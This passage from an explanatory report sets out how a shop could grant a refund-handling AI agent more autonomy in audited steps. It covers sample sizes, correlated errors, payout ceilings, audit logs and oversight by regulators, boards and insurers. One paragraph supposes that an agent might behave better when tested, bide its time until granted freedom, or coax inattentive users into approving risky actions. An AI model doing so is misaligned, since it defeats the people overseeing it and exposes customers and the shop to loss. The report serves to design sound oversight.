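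The calculation changes when the harm has no such limit. A rate of 1 in 100 is plainly unacceptable for revealing a customer's address to someone dangerous. The auditors can check for this in conversations about refunds of any size, so they could collect 4,603 cases in two or three months. They should do so at least once before the first step.

A test that allows no serious errors also fails many good agents. An agent that makes a serious error in only 1 in 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of completing 459 cases without one, and only a 10% chance of passing all five steps at the first attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires a power analysis, which calculates how often a test would pass an agent that deserves to pass. If the auditors check 662 cases and allow one serious error, the test protects equally well against a bad agent, and the good agent's chance of passing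 each step rises to 86%.

The shop has to choose between these tests in advance. If it started with 459 cases and extended the sample only after finding an error, it would give a bad agent a second chance to pass. For the same reason, the plan shouldn't allow unlimited retests. After a failure, the step should go back to the reviewers.

Monitoring is limited too, because a 5% sample can detect a sudden failure much better than a slow decline. With 2,500 refunds a month, the sample contains 125. If the serious error rate jumped to 2%, the auditors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one serious error within a month, but at 0.5% the chance would be only 47%.

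### What the tests could miss

These calculations all assume independent errors, which is unrealistic when the same trick can work on many accounts. Suppose the 459 cases consist of groups of ten similar requests, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 83 independent cases. The auditors could then rule out only an error rate above about 5%. Sampling different customers, products and weeks can reduce the problem but not remove it, because the auditors don't know which cases the agent will treat alike. The payout ceilings are better protection because they hold even if every error occurs on the same night.

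Records from supervised work can also mislead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, people approve 100% of an agent's proposals, but only after correcting the same important error each time, and nobody corrects it once the agent works alone. Rubber-stamping can produce a low correction rate too, so Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted errors. To avoid both problems, the shop should save the agent's proposal before staff see it, and the auditors should judge it without knowing what staff decided.

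Even then, customers may behave differently once no person is checking, for example if word spreads that refunds under $62 are automatic. Only evidence from unsupervised work can show whether they do, so the draft plan includes a check of the first 250 refunds after each step. Utah's review of 1,000 renewals after the fact serves the same purpose. Checking afterward works for refunds because the shop can afford a few wrong ones while it learns. It would be a poor approach for an action that could badly hurt someone the first time it went wrong.

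An audit of any practical size is unlikely to reveal rare large losses. If one refund in 10,000 triggers a disaster, an audit of 459 cases will miss the problem more than 95% of the time. At 2,500 refunds a month, that rate would mean about three disasters a year. Prohibiting the actions that could cause a disaster is better than relying on an audit to detect the risk, so the draft plan doesn't let the agent change bank accounts, however good its record. But this only works for dangers that somebody has thought of.

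An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, it may answer stored complaints more carefully than it answers live customers who argue back. The draft plan therefore counts only real requests, and the auditors choose their sample after the agent has acted. An agent that did want more freedom could still behave well until it had it. Feng and colleagues also suggest that such an agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. An acceptance criterion based on past behaviour can't reliably detect such an agent. The shop can only keep the ceilings outside the agent's control and low enough for the shop to survive the agent's worst behaviour.

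The refund agent is an easy case because it does one job. A general-purpose agent that browses the web, writes code and sends email can do too many things to list in a plan. Plans could instead be written for kinds of action rather than whole agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping separate records for each kind of action and not transferring evidence between them. But an agent with 40 kinds of action would need 40 × 459, or 18,360, audited cases to take one step in each, and testing each kind separately wouldn't cover dangerous combinations of actions. A plan for such an agent can realistically cover a few common, well-understood actions, with a person approving the rest.

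The draft plan handles interacting limits mainly by changing only one. A plan that also lengthened unattended shifts would need a test of both changes together. *Separating Capability from Permission* makes a similar point about multi-agent systems, whose combined capability can be a level higher than any single agent's. If the refund agent starts passing work to another agent, the auditors need to test the two together.

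### Who could authorize and audit such a plan

No regulator approves refund agents before use, so the shop's owners would have to authorise the plan themselves. This makes the plan easy to loosen, because the people who benefit from a higher limit could rewrite an acceptance criterion after the agent failed it. A device manufacturer would generally need the FDA's permission to do that. The shop could reduce this risk by requiring its board or an outside accountant to approve every amendment.

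Even US banks, which are heavily supervised, currently have no official template for an agent's change plan. Akhtyamov notes that in April 2026 US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version. The regulators also announced a request for information on how banks use AI.

Utah shows how a government could fill such a gap. The state can demand evidence from a company because the company needs temporary relief from the usual rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant a relief agreement alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each agreement a "controlled test" of one way of delivering a regulated service. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that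 state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the programme. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. The published results came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. And Utah couldn't offer the refund shop the same bargain, because the shop doesn't need relief from any licensing rule.

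Private bodies might have more influence over a shop. Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits such as METR or companies could issue autonomy certificates. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes hard ceilings on an agent's "agency" and insurance premiums that rise with it. That proposal assumes agency can be measured from signals inside the model, which is still a hypothesis, but an insurer could start more simply by covering the refund agent's losses only while the $8,000 ceiling was in force and the audits were up to date. Because it pays for the losses, an insurer has a reason to be strict, while a certifier paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. However, the insurer would care mostly about losses it had to cover, and might ignore harm to customers who never made a claim.

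Whoever audits the plan needs to see the rejected changes as well as the successful ones. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the software recorded every proposed change before using it, including those it rejected, and linked the records so that nobody could remove or reorder one unnoticed. With such a log, an auditor could see whether the shop had tried twenty versions and reported only the one that passed. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for keeping records of AI coding agents, adds a useful check on whether each piece of evidence is newer than the change it supports. It also reports that, among the sessions it examined in which code was changed, about a quarter ended without verification, even though a person was present at the end of each.

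At each step, people should judge the 459 cases that decide whether the limit goes up, even though leaving them to another AI model would be less work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence, mostly from preprints, that AI judges can share errors even when they come from different model families. An AI auditor might therefore accept the same false claims as the refund agent. The paper proposes that if an AI judge selects an update under an FDA change plan, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation. The shop could still use an AI auditor to find suspicious refunds for people to examine.
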